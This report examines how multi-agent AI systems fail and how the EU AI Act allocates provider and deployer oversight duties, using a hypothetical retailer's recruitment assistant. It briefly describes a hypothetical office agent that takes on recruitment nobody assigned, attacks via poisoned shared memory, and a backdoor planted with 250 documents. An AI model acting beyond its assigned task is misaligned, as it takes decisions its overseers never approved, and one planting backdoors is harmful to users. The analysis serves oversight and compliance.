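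This doesn't necessarily make the overall rate worse. If each of 20 steps fails on 2% of applications, the chain fails on at most 40% of them, when no two failures fall on the same application, and at least 2%, when every step fails on the same ones. The chain's success rate therefore lies between 60% and 98%, and the 67% from the formula is already near the bottom of that range.

Dependent mistakes do more damage to checking. Suppose the vendor adds a reviewer agent, and the scorer and the reviewer each misjudge 2% of applications. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04% of applications, or about one a week. If the reviewer runs on the same model and misreads the same CVs, it will approve all eight of the scorer's daily mistakes.

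The 98% figure is itself hard to trust, because a vendor that tests each step with correct input doesn't learn how that step performs after an earlier one has dropped the cover letter. However, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) points out that later steps sometimes correct earlier errors, so a failed step doesn't always spoil the result. The formula is a good reason to be suspicious of long chains, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular chain will perform.

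### A routine update in a hospital

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives a hypothetical example in which nothing breaks. A large hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients. Each system has passed its own legal assessment and performs acceptably in isolation. The hospital's clinical information system feeds the output of one to the next.

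- System A estimates a patient's risk of death within 30 days or of major complications. Doctors use the score to schedule and plan the operation.
- System B monitors the patient during surgery and suggests how much anaesthetic to give. It is more cautious with patients whom System A has rated as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward afterwards. It uses System A's risk class to set its alarm thresholds, which are tight for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk ones, so that staff don't become numb to constant alarms.
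- System D helps to allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from the probability of deterioration that System C calculates.

The provider of System A then recalibrates the model on a larger, more recent group of patients and releases it as a routine update. The new version is more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update alone probably doesn't count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

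But the same score now refers to a different patient population. Systems B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range their makers tested, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. System D depends on System C, so the error can also affect decisions about beds and discharges. A patient once classed as high-risk might now be classed as low-risk and get a looser alarm threshold. The nurse on the ward would not notice the problem, because the sign of it is an alarm that doesn't sound.

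Schnurr concludes that the combined system can have a new risk profile even if no single part has changed substantially, and that it isn't obvious where to locate the modification or who should be responsible for it. Whether the law treats such a combination as one system is a separate question.

The retailer could run into the same problem. Suppose the enrichment company improves its records to include more of each candidate's past jobs. Scores rise for people with long careers, but the shortlist cut-off stays where the retailer set it when the records were less complete. Younger candidates drop off the shortlist. The analyst's monthly comparison might pick this up, but the explanation would be in a release note that the enrichment company may not have sent.

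### Finding the step that went wrong

When a candidate complains, the retailer will want to know where the process failed. Researchers call this task failure attribution. They test a method by giving it the log of a failed run and having it identify the agent responsible and the earliest decisive error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in one run and a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

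*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the problem of identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step, along with Who&When, a collection of failed runs. Nugteren reports that state-of-the-art AI identified the agent in only 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the logs, and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain.

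Methods have improved a lot since then. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that their method, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, found the agent in 69.6% of the 184 runs in Who&When and the exact step in 46.2%. It works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive content that recurs from step to step, so the model reads fewer irrelevant records. When given the whole log instead, the same model found the exact step in 28.3% of runs. This simpler approach succeeded in only two of the 58 longer runs, which averaged 52 steps. *DeFA* (2026), which also traces how steps depend on one another, reached 52.7% at best for the exact step, using GLM-5.2.

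Errors in very long runs are still much harder to locate. Luo and colleagues also tested two lighter models on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The models found the exact step where the error occurred in 21.8% and 23.6% of the runs, and came within five steps about a third of the time. Unlike in the Who&When test, the models did not receive the correct answer to the task, so length may not explain the whole drop.

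Some published scores are far higher, but they come from artificial errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of a larger collection, Who&When Pro, inserted errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed. Duan and colleagues' method found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of the collection's text-based failures. On two sets of natural failures, the same method, trained separately on each, found the exact step in 27.1% and 37.5% of cases.

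The artificial errors may be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops at the step with the inserted error, so a method that always blames the last step containing any reasoning is right in 99.7% of cases. Duan and colleagues' own check is consistent with this. Their method still scored 86.8% after they hid the content words, which suggests that it needs very little information about what the agents were discussing.

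For the retailer, a shortlist of possible faulty steps may be more realistic than an exact answer. On one of the natural sets, Duan and colleagues' top three candidates included the faulty step 77.8% of the time. Those runs averaged only about nine steps, so a random ranking would have placed it in the top three 34.6% of the time, but a vendor's engineer can look at three steps fairly quickly.

The retailer is in a worse position than the researchers, who had the logs and knew that every run had failed. The retailer's logs are spread among several companies, and a wrongly rejected candidate looks the same in its database as a rightly rejected one.

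Sometimes no agent is at fault for a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of one agent using out-of-date information to make a plausible but wrong plan, which another agent then carries out faithfully. It recommends checking the surrounding software first, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. This will frustrate a manager who wants to identify a specific agent as the cause, but it is better than retraining the wrong component.

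People can often work out what happened in a run if they have the log and enough time. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* reached an agreement score of 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On software runs averaging 120 steps, the score was 0.67.

### Orchestration errors in a security model

Security researchers usually start from a harm and ask what would have to go wrong to cause it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) does this for a healthcare assistant. It models the orchestrator as a separate component with a planner, an executor that calls tools, and a pipeline for intermediate data. It then presents an attack-defence tree for each of three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaked health records, and loss of service. Each tree has the harm at the top, and its branches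 show how an attacker could cause it.

Each attack route has two stages, the preconditions and then the attack itself. Misrouted tasks and a poisoned shared memory belong to the second stage, because an attacker can cause them only after compromising the orchestration workflow. The researchers scored how easy each route would be to exploit using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws, then recalculated the scores with defences in place. Different kinds of attack often converged on a few main routes and shared choke points, so a defence at one of those points could block several attacks. The researchers give orchestration logic as an example of a choke point and consistency checks on the orchestrator as an example of a defence.

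This helps an organisation decide where to spend its security budget, but it leaves out accidents. A bad update can misroute tasks without anyone breaking in, and nobody attacked Schnurr's hospital. A consistency check could still help with some accidents. At the retailer, it might confirm that every application went through the same steps and that the scoring agent received both the cover letter and the CV.

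### Whether oversight should move to the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg argue that agents require a fundamental shift in oversight towards the orchestration layer. Agents plan and act across separate systems, usually together with other agents, so tests of individual components reveal too little about how the whole system behaves, and a system made of compliant parts may not itself be compliant. An orchestrating agent assigns the work, supervises it and collects the results, so it is more able to spread a problem than any single agent.

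At the retailer, this would mean that someone checks not only the score but also which agents handled an application, what each one received, and whether the software skipped or repeated a step. A person who did that on Tuesday could have noticed the missing cover letter. Hacker and Holweg propose something more administrative, a mandatory protocol for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, with minimum review intervals, a defined scope for each review and written records of the outcome. They see no major urgency for wider reform of the AI Act.

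Their approach works best when one company controls the orchestration. Nugteren is mainly concerned with agents that cross organisational boundaries, where nobody can see the whole interaction. Suppose a candidate uses a personal AI agent to arrange a job interview with a retailer. The retailer's assistant offers three morning appointments, and the candidate's agent declines them all because of a standing rule about mornings. The assistant then closes the application, as its settings require after three refusals. The candidate loses the interview without the candidate or anyone at the retailer having decided anything. The retailer's log would show the three refusals but not the reason for them.

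Under the AI Act, each provider analyses the interactions its own system encounters, but Nugteren finds no mechanism for sharing the results when the harm involves several systems. Incident reports can also go to different bodies, since providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. The brief recommends verifiable identifiers for agents, logs detailed enough to reconstruct an exchange, and joint investigations. These measures would help the retailer after the event, but they wouldn't let its recruiters stop the other agent.

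Within a single company's product, the orchestration layer also becomes a single point of failure if supervisors depend on it for their information, their approval points and their stop button. One of the eight tasks on Hacker and Holweg's list is inserting pauses for human approval. A faulty update could skip those pauses and record that none was necessary, so the recruiter would lose both the approval point and the evidence that it was missing. An attacker could also exploit the central control that makes the layer convenient for defenders.

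*Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that people often mistake orchestration for the whole set of guardrails, when it can apply only the rules that software can check with the information available at runtime. An orchestrator can block an email to an address that isn't on a list, but it is much less able to assess whether the retailer's hiring policy is fair.

Despite these objections, the orchestrator is worth watching because it is still the best place to see an application's whole route within the product. The objections are a reason to keep some controls outside it, though. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "oversight layer" with a monitor that detects when somebody should intervene and an interface for doing so. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also concludes that oversight mechanisms should be external constraints.

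The retailer can build a modest version with its existing systems. Its email service records how many messages the assistant sends. If recruiters approved 380 emails and 400 went out, 20 bypassed the approval point, whatever the vendor's log shows. An administrator can then withdraw the email plugin's access from the retailer's side, without relying on the orchestrator to execute a stop command.

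## Settling whether an organisation is a deployer, a provider or both

The retailer has started to change the vendor's product. Its IT staff have connected a CV-enrichment plugin and may add their own checks around the software. Under the AI Act, a customer that changes a system enough can become its provider and take over duties from the vendor, even if the contract calls the customer "the deployer".

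The role is easiest to work out by asking four questions in this order:

1. Who is the original provider? This is usually the vendor, but the definitions in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act count supply "for own use" as putting into service, so a retailer that builds a tool purely for its own recruiters is a provider too.
2. Is the system high-risk?
3. Has a customer or another outsider since put its name on the system, substantially modified it, or given it a high-risk purpose?
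4. Has anyone retrained the underlying model so heavily that it counts as a new one? This question has a separate test and leads to separate duties.

The retailer uses the system, so it is a deployer whatever the answers are. If it is also a provider, it has both roles.

### Whether the system is high-risk

Classification depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk purposes, which for recruitment include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The retailer's assistant scores candidates, so its purpose is on the list.

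The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation on 19 May, give the most detailed official reading of the test. They cover an exemption that vendors will be keen to use, which lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include interview scheduling, acknowledgement emails and checks of professional registration numbers. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. A suitability score for a named candidate almost certainly counts as profiling.

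Putting a recruiter in charge of a system does not remove its high-risk status. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. In one of its examples, recruiters can override every ranking, but the system is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. A provider seeking the exemption for preparatory work may cite the recruiter's role as evidence, but merely requiring somebody to click "approve" is not enough. This seems right, because high-risk systems must have human oversight, and if oversight removed the high-risk status, it would also remove the duty to provide it.

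Vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into pieces. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would treat them as a single system, including when they are agents that act through linked steps. In the three-agent version of the assistant, the summarising agent would be part of the high-risk system because the score depends on its summary, even though it might look like a preparatory tool by itself. A calendar function could stay outside the system if it is separable and nothing it produces affects the assessment.

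That reading concerns Annex III uses such as recruitment, so it does not directly resolve the earlier hospital example, where the software is a medical device. It also does not settle who the provider is when a customer combines parts from different companies.

Disclaimers may not protect the seller of a general assistant. If the seller presents the product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. For example, a company that bans use for recruitment in its terms but demonstrates CV ranking in its sales video would not have consistently excluded that use.

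Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance blog Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. That version does not seem to have appeared by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a new draft template for fundamental rights assessments but no finished classification guidelines. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on the change of role under Article 25, which raises the harder questions.

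### Three ways for a deployer to become a provider

The July 2026 amendments changed Article 25's rules on cooperation between companies but left the three routes in Article 25(1) as they were. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page carries the Commission's copy of the amended text and marks the changed paragraphs.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The retailer could do this without changing the software, by renaming the assistant after itself and adding its logo. This is the only route where the Article expressly allows for a contract that allocates the obligations differently. Signing a rejection email probably doesn't count, because that puts the retailer's name on the output, not the system, but the Article doesn't address this.

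The second route applies when someone makes a **substantial modification** to a high-risk system and it remains high-risk. A change counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements). It must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A small unplanned change might therefore qualify, even though a large one that the provider planned for would not.

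This makes the vendor's assessment very important to its customers, even if they have never seen it. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment, because its scope determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. A vendor that assesses its product for one narrow use has less to prove but leaves its customers more exposed to that burden.

The idea of a substantial modification comes from older EU product law. Schnurr reduces the test there to a rule of thumb that a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and makes new protective measures necessary. This leaves a lot of room for argument about software that changes every few weeks. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can matter, such as fine-tuning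 the model, adding outside tools, connecting new data sources, revising the system prompt or replacing safeguards. The list would also include changes to human oversight arrangements, so under it a retailer that replaced the vendor's approval point with a weekly review might be modifying the system without changing any of the vendor's code.

The third route applies when somebody changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. No technical change is necessary.

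### What the new role adds

A company that takes any of these routes must meet the provider's obligations under Article 16. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it generally has to help the new provider.

The new provider has to ensure the system meets the requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It also has to carry out the conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and monitor how it performs in use. Its oversight duties are much heavier than a deployer's, because it has to design the oversight arrangements and be able to show that they work, whereas a deployer can largely staff the arrangements that the vendor designed.

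The Act treats a substantially modified system as new, and the system needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a company needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. The retailer would have to see the vendor's tests to know which ones it could skip.

### When fine-tuning creates a new model

The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as the recruitment assistant, from the general-purpose model inside it, and the model has its own provider with its own duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, explains that the Act doesn't specify what kind of modification turns an existing general-purpose model into a new one. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under their indicative test, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new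 one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the vendor fine-tunes its model on a year of the retailer's applications, at 400 a day and 2,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), the training set contains 292 million tokens. If the model company trained the original on 3 trillion tokens, and each token takes about the same computation in both cases, one pass over the applications uses roughly 0.01% of the original computation. The vendor would need more than 3,400 passes to reach a third.

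If a company modifies a model enough to become its provider, its duties cover only the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide. For example, the company would add details of the new training data to the original documentation. Schnurr also describes a principle that exempts models a company uses purely for internal processes, but only if the model poses no systemic risk, the process isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. A retailer that uses a model to rank job applicants would struggle to meet the last condition.

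These guidelines aren't binding either, but the European Commission has said they will guide enforcement, and its enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026.

Computation is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. In their poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with just 250 documents, a serious change that took almost no computation. The rules on systems cover some of what this test misses. Fine-tuning that uses a tiny fraction of the original computation could still be a substantial modification of the recruitment assistant if the provider hadn't planned for it and it made scores less accurate for some groups of candidates. Someone who fine-tunes a high-risk system therefore has to apply both tests, which may give different results.

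### Four versions of the retailer's case

| What the retailer does | Its likely role | Clear or disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the assistant as sold | Deployer | Clear |
| Adds the CV-enrichment plugin | Deployer, and possibly provider as well | Disputed |
| Builds a screening tool on a general assistant | Provider and deployer | Clear |
| Has staff who informally compare CVs with a general chatbot | Deployer, and possibly provider as well | Disputed |

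#### The assistant as sold

The first answer is clear only while the retailer stays within the use the vendor assessed. Schnurr's paper describes a very similar retailer, whose screening system passed its assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate them.

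Schnurr then discusses smaller changes separately and leaves them unresolved. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, retrain it each year on the latest applications, or adjust the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Adjusting the settings seems the safest of these, because a vendor that supplies a control presumably expects customers to use it, but customers may still be able to choose an untested value.

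A retailer could unwittingly become a provider by using the system for other jobs, even if the software doesn't change. The candidate in the earlier example applied to be a store manager. If the vendor assessed its product only for shop-floor jobs, using it for that candidate may have been outside the assessment from the first day. Schnurr finds it ambiguous whether widening the use within recruitment is enough to make an organisation a provider.

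A fourth change in the paper is that the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The vendor is already the provider, so the retailer's role doesn't change, but the vendor may need to reassess the product.

#### The CV-enrichment plugin

The assistant is still used for recruitment after the retailer connects the plugin, so its purpose probably hasn't changed. The retailer's role then depends on whether the vendor foresaw this kind of addition and whether the plugin affects compliance.

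There is a good case that the plugin affects compliance. It is both an outside tool and a new data source, and if it attaches the wrong person's history to a file, the scores become less accurate. It also resembles one of the European Commission's high-risk examples, a background-check system that combines employment history with online information and flags problems such as unexplained gaps.

The Commission exempts a tool that checks a professional registration and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The enrichment plugin is much further from a simple factual check, because it returns free text that the model then uses to score the candidate. This weakens any reply from the retailer that the plugin only looks things up, as recruiters have always done. A general ability to accept plugins is also weak evidence that the vendor assessed this one, though the retailer could argue that the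 vendor must have planned for them.

Before connecting anything, the retailer should ask the vendor in writing whether the conformity assessment covers the plugin. If the vendor says no or doesn't answer, the retailer should plan for the possibility of becoming the provider.

#### A screening tool on a general assistant

In Schnurr's version, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant and connects to it through an API. The company's tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs in a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system under the third route, because it has given the assistant a new purpose, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

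The basic definition of a provider appears to give the same result, since the retailer has developed a recruitment tool and put it into service for its own use. The retailer would have to carry out a conformity assessment even if the work took one developer an afternoon.

#### Recruiters with a chatbot

The most common of these situations may be the least settled. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it less clear whether this use makes the company a provider.

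Some of this use looks harmless under the draft guidelines. Sorting degrees into standard categories, without giving them any evaluative weight, may be only preparatory. Assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the job description is more than preparatory, because it can restrict who reaches the next stage. A recruiter can move from sorting to assessing by adding "and who is the best fit?" to a request.

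It is also unclear whose act changes the purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from the intended purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. One recruiter ignoring the assistant's terms seems closer to such misuse than to a company giving a product a new purpose. But if the HR department circulates a standard prompt for comparing candidates, the company has in effect built a simple version of the screening tool.

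The draft's position on disclaimers complicates this. The third route covers only systems that nobody has classified as high-risk. If the seller's broad marketing brings recruitment within the chatbot's intended purpose, the chatbot should already have been classified as high-risk when the retailer bought it. The seller would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer, whose staff use it as advertised, might be only a deployer. Two retailers could therefore use different chatbots in the same way but have different roles because the sellers marketed the chatbots differently.

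### Agents that take on a high-risk task nobody chose

Suppose the retailer gives a general office agent access to its mailboxes and calendars, and a store manager tells it to sort out the staffing gap on Saturdays. The agent finds 60 old job applications in a shared mailbox, picks six people and invites them to interviews, although it could have rearranged shifts or contacted a temp agency. It has filtered job applications, which is a high-risk purpose, but neither the retailer nor the agent's seller chose to use it for recruitment.

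Schnurr thinks the third route fits agents like this poorly, because it assumes that someone deliberately chose the system's purpose. General-purpose systems also lack an initial conformity assessment to compare the new behaviour with. The European Commission's draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", but the word "intended" makes it unclear whether the draft covers this case.

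A low threshold would bring the agent within the high-risk rules as soon as it does a high-risk task. The main argument for this is that the 54 people it passed over are in the same position as if the retailer had bought a screening tool. A low threshold would also stop companies from benefiting by keeping an agent's purpose vague. The threshold affects more than the retailer's role, because if the agent isn't a high-risk system, neither its seller nor the retailer has any duties under the high-risk rules, including the duty to provide human oversight.

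The argument for a high threshold starts with the wording of the Act. Someone has to modify the intended purpose, which is set out in the provider's documents, and an agent's unexpected behaviour doesn't change those documents. A company should also complete a conformity assessment before it puts a system into service, and it can't assess a task it doesn't know about. Schnurr is concerned about proportionality, because people use general-purpose systems for many kinds of work and a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr's paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which have an obvious interest in a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because a shop that uses an AI office assistant can't realistically do a software vendor's compliance work.

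A threshold based on what the company knows might work better than either extreme. The first Saturday shortlist would be an accident, but if the retailer found out and left the agent's access unchanged, the second would look much more like a decision to use the agent for recruitment. The rule would also have to cover what the retailer ought to have known, or it would reward companies that never read their logs. Neither the Act nor the draft guidelines adopts such a rule, so for now the retailer's safest course is to keep the general agent out of any mailbox that contains job applications.

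## Reading the deployer's oversight duties under the EU AI Act

If the vendor confirms in writing that its conformity assessment covers the enrichment plugin, the retailer is only a deployer, and most of its duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes a deployer's obligations as managing the risks of how an organisation uses a system in practice. Many of these duties depend on work the provider has to do first, so it helps to read the provider's duties before the retailer's.

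### What the provider has to make possible

Article 14, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider has to enable the deployer's supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
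- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The vendor owes all this to the retailer even though it rents the model from another company. It can't excuse an unexplained score by saying that the model company keeps its methods secret, because Article 14 applies to the whole system the vendor sells.

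Article 14(3) lets a provider use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system before sale, when that is technically feasible, or identify one that is appropriate for the deployer to carry out. The recruitment vendor might build in an approval point for every rejection and also specify that someone at the retailer compares a sample of summaries with the original CVs each week. The approval point works from the first day, but the weekly comparison happens only if a manager at the retailer reads about it, finds someone to do it and gives them the time.

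The Act doesn't favor either kind of measure, so a vendor can save money by leaving much of the oversight to its customers. But the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A vendor whose assistant takes 1,200 actions a day would struggle to defend a single line telling customers to review outputs carefully. Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, and not for recruitment. Two people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

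### How a gap in the instructions becomes a gap in oversight

The retailer learns about the second kind of measure from the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be complete, correct and clear. They must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, known circumstances that could create risks, any changes the provider has planned, and the oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and read the logs.

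Article 26 relies on the provider's instructions for use throughout. The deployer has to follow them when using the system and base its monitoring on them. It can organise its staff as it likes, but the purpose is to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

Suppose the vendor's tests of the three-agent version of the assistant showed that the summarising agent often drops candidates' explanations for career gaps, but the vendor's only warning in the instructions is that summaries may be incomplete. The retailer bases its training and monitoring plan on those instructions, so recruiters don't learn to open the cover letter when they see a gap, and nobody counts the missing explanations. The retailer has done roughly what Article 26 requires and still hasn't noticed the fault. The vendor has probably breached Article 13, but an applicant for a store manager job may still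 be assessed without their explanation.

The enrichment plugin could cause a similar problem. Even if the vendor's assessment covers the plugin, the instructions may include no guidance on how far to trust the text it adds, because the vendor wrote them for the standard product.

A retailer should treat the instructions as a minimum, however, because its duty to appoint competent supervisors is separate and its duties under other laws continue. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer*, deployers are best placed to understand how they will use a system and can spot significant risks that nobody foresaw during development. Recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties, but this one supports that reading.

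The retailer seems safe to add a check of its own, such as reading ten cover letters a day, because it controls its own staff. Dropping a check that the vendor specified would breach Article 26, and might also raise the question of whether the retailer had substantially modified the system.

The best time to find these gaps is before signing the contract. Recital 72, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the instructions as a way to help deployers choose the right system. They can help with that choice only if deployers see them before buying.

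### Article 26, duty by duty

#### Following the instructions

The relevant instructions are those that accompany the high-risk system, so the retailer follows the vendor's document and doesn't have to write its own from the model company's technical papers. But if the model company's public terms exclude hiring decisions, the retailer should ask the vendor to explain the conflict before relying on the assistant.

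Article 26 requires "technical and organisational measures" to make sure staff follow the instructions, so sending recruiters a PDF of them is unlikely to be enough. For example, if the vendor assessed the product only for shop-floor jobs, the retailer could remove the assistant from the screen where recruiters handle management vacancies.

#### Assigning supervisors

The deployer must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A reviewer agent therefore can't fill the role, however accurate it is. The Act doesn't specify training hours, qualifications or a ratio of supervisors to decisions.

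A recruiter needs to know what kinds of mistakes a rented model makes with CVs, but not how the model works internally. They depend on the vendor's instructions to learn about these mistakes. Their authority covers the retailer's own use of the system, so they can't correct the model, but they can reject its score, hold an email and ask for the assistant to be switched off. The retailer has to make sure that no manager punishes them for doing so.

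"Support" is the vaguest of the four terms and may matter most when a system's components come from outside suppliers. If a strange sentence appears in a candidate's file, the recruiter needs someone in IT who can find out which plugin added it and a contact at the vendor who will answer. Without that help, even a well-trained recruiter with full authority can only guess where the sentence came from.

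#### Checking input data

A deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, but only "to the extent" that it controls the data. The Act defines input data as data that a system is given or acquires directly, and from which it produces an output. This covers the CV and the text from the enrichment plugin, but not the data the model company used for training.

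The retailer clearly controls the job description and the hiring policy. If the policy still lists a qualification that the retailer stopped requiring last year, the retailer is at fault for the resulting bad scores. It has much less control over CVs, although it chooses what the application form asks for.

The enrichment data is harder to classify. The retailer can't edit the enrichment company's records, but it chose to connect them and can disconnect them. That seems like enough control to make it responsible for whether this kind of data belongs in a hiring decision. If the enrichment company finds plenty of information about office workers but almost nothing about people who have worked in shops, the retailer can discover this by looking at a few dozen files. It would then have trouble arguing that the data was representative for its vacancies. It would have a better defence if a single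 record were wrong and nothing in the file revealed the mistake.

#### Monitoring, informing and suspending

The retailer has to monitor the assistant and, where relevant, pass what it learns to the vendor, which has its own duty to collect information about customers' experience with the system. The retailer can't inspect the hosted model, so it has to rely mostly on results, such as the analyst's monthly shortlisting rates. Article 12 helps a little by requiring the vendor to build in automatic logging of events relevant to this monitoring.

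The threshold for suspending use is fairly low. If the retailer has reason to consider that using the assistant as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) without undue delay, and suspend use. The retailer doesn't have to show which component is at fault. A sharp fall in the shortlisting rate for older candidates might be reason enough, even if the vendor, the model company and the enrichment company blame one another.

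The text refers to suspending the use of "that system", so the retailer has to stop its own use of the assistant, while the model company will go on serving its other customers. It is less clear whether the retailer could disconnect only the enrichment plugin and keep using the assistant. That seems defensible if the plugin is plainly the cause and the vendor has tested the assistant without it. Otherwise the retailer would be guessing that it had disconnected the right component.

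To suspend the system, the retailer also needs another way to process 400 applications a day. If it has dismissed half its recruiters and has no manual process, it will find reasons to delay.

After a serious incident, the deployer must send further notices, starting with the provider. Serious incidents include infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory rejections could qualify without any physical harm.

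#### Keeping logs

Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. At the retailer's volume, six months of logs cover about 73,000 applications and 218,000 actions.

This duty also applies only to logs under the deployer's control, and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. Neither article covers the records that the model company and the enrichment company hold, because neither company is the assistant's provider or deployer. Those companies might delete the details after 30 days without breaching the Act's rules on logs.

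The Act doesn't define control over logs. If the vendor's dashboard lets the retailer download logs for 30 days before deleting them, a regulator could reasonably argue that the retailer controlled them during that time and should have made a copy. An automatic weekly export would avoid this argument at little expense. If candidates can still bring a claim after six months, the "appropriate" retention period for recruitment logs is presumably longer.

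#### Telling workers and candidates

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Outside candidates aren't workers, so for the recruitment assistant this duty matters mainly when existing employees apply for other jobs at the retailer. This adds to any existing duty to inform or consult staff, including under a 2002 EU directive that the European Commission's *Recital 92* page mentions.

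Article 26 also requires a deployer to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or assist in making them. Because assisting counts, the retailer owes this notice to all 400 daily applicants even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The notice doesn't have to name the model company. Article 26 sets no deadline for it, but the application form is the obvious place, because a candidate who learns about the assistant from a rejection email can no longer add an explanation that the summary might have missed.

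### Banks, public bodies and the impact assessment

If a financial institution complies with the EU internal governance rules that already apply to it, the Act treats its monitoring obligation as fulfilled. It keeps the AI logs with its other regulatory records. The rule depends on the type of institution, so a bank that bought the retailer's assistant could apparently use it for hiring too. The bank would still have to appoint supervisors, check its input data and inform candidates. The provision refers only to "the monitoring obligation", which suggests that the duties to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents also remain, although a bank could argue otherwise because they are in the same subparagraph.

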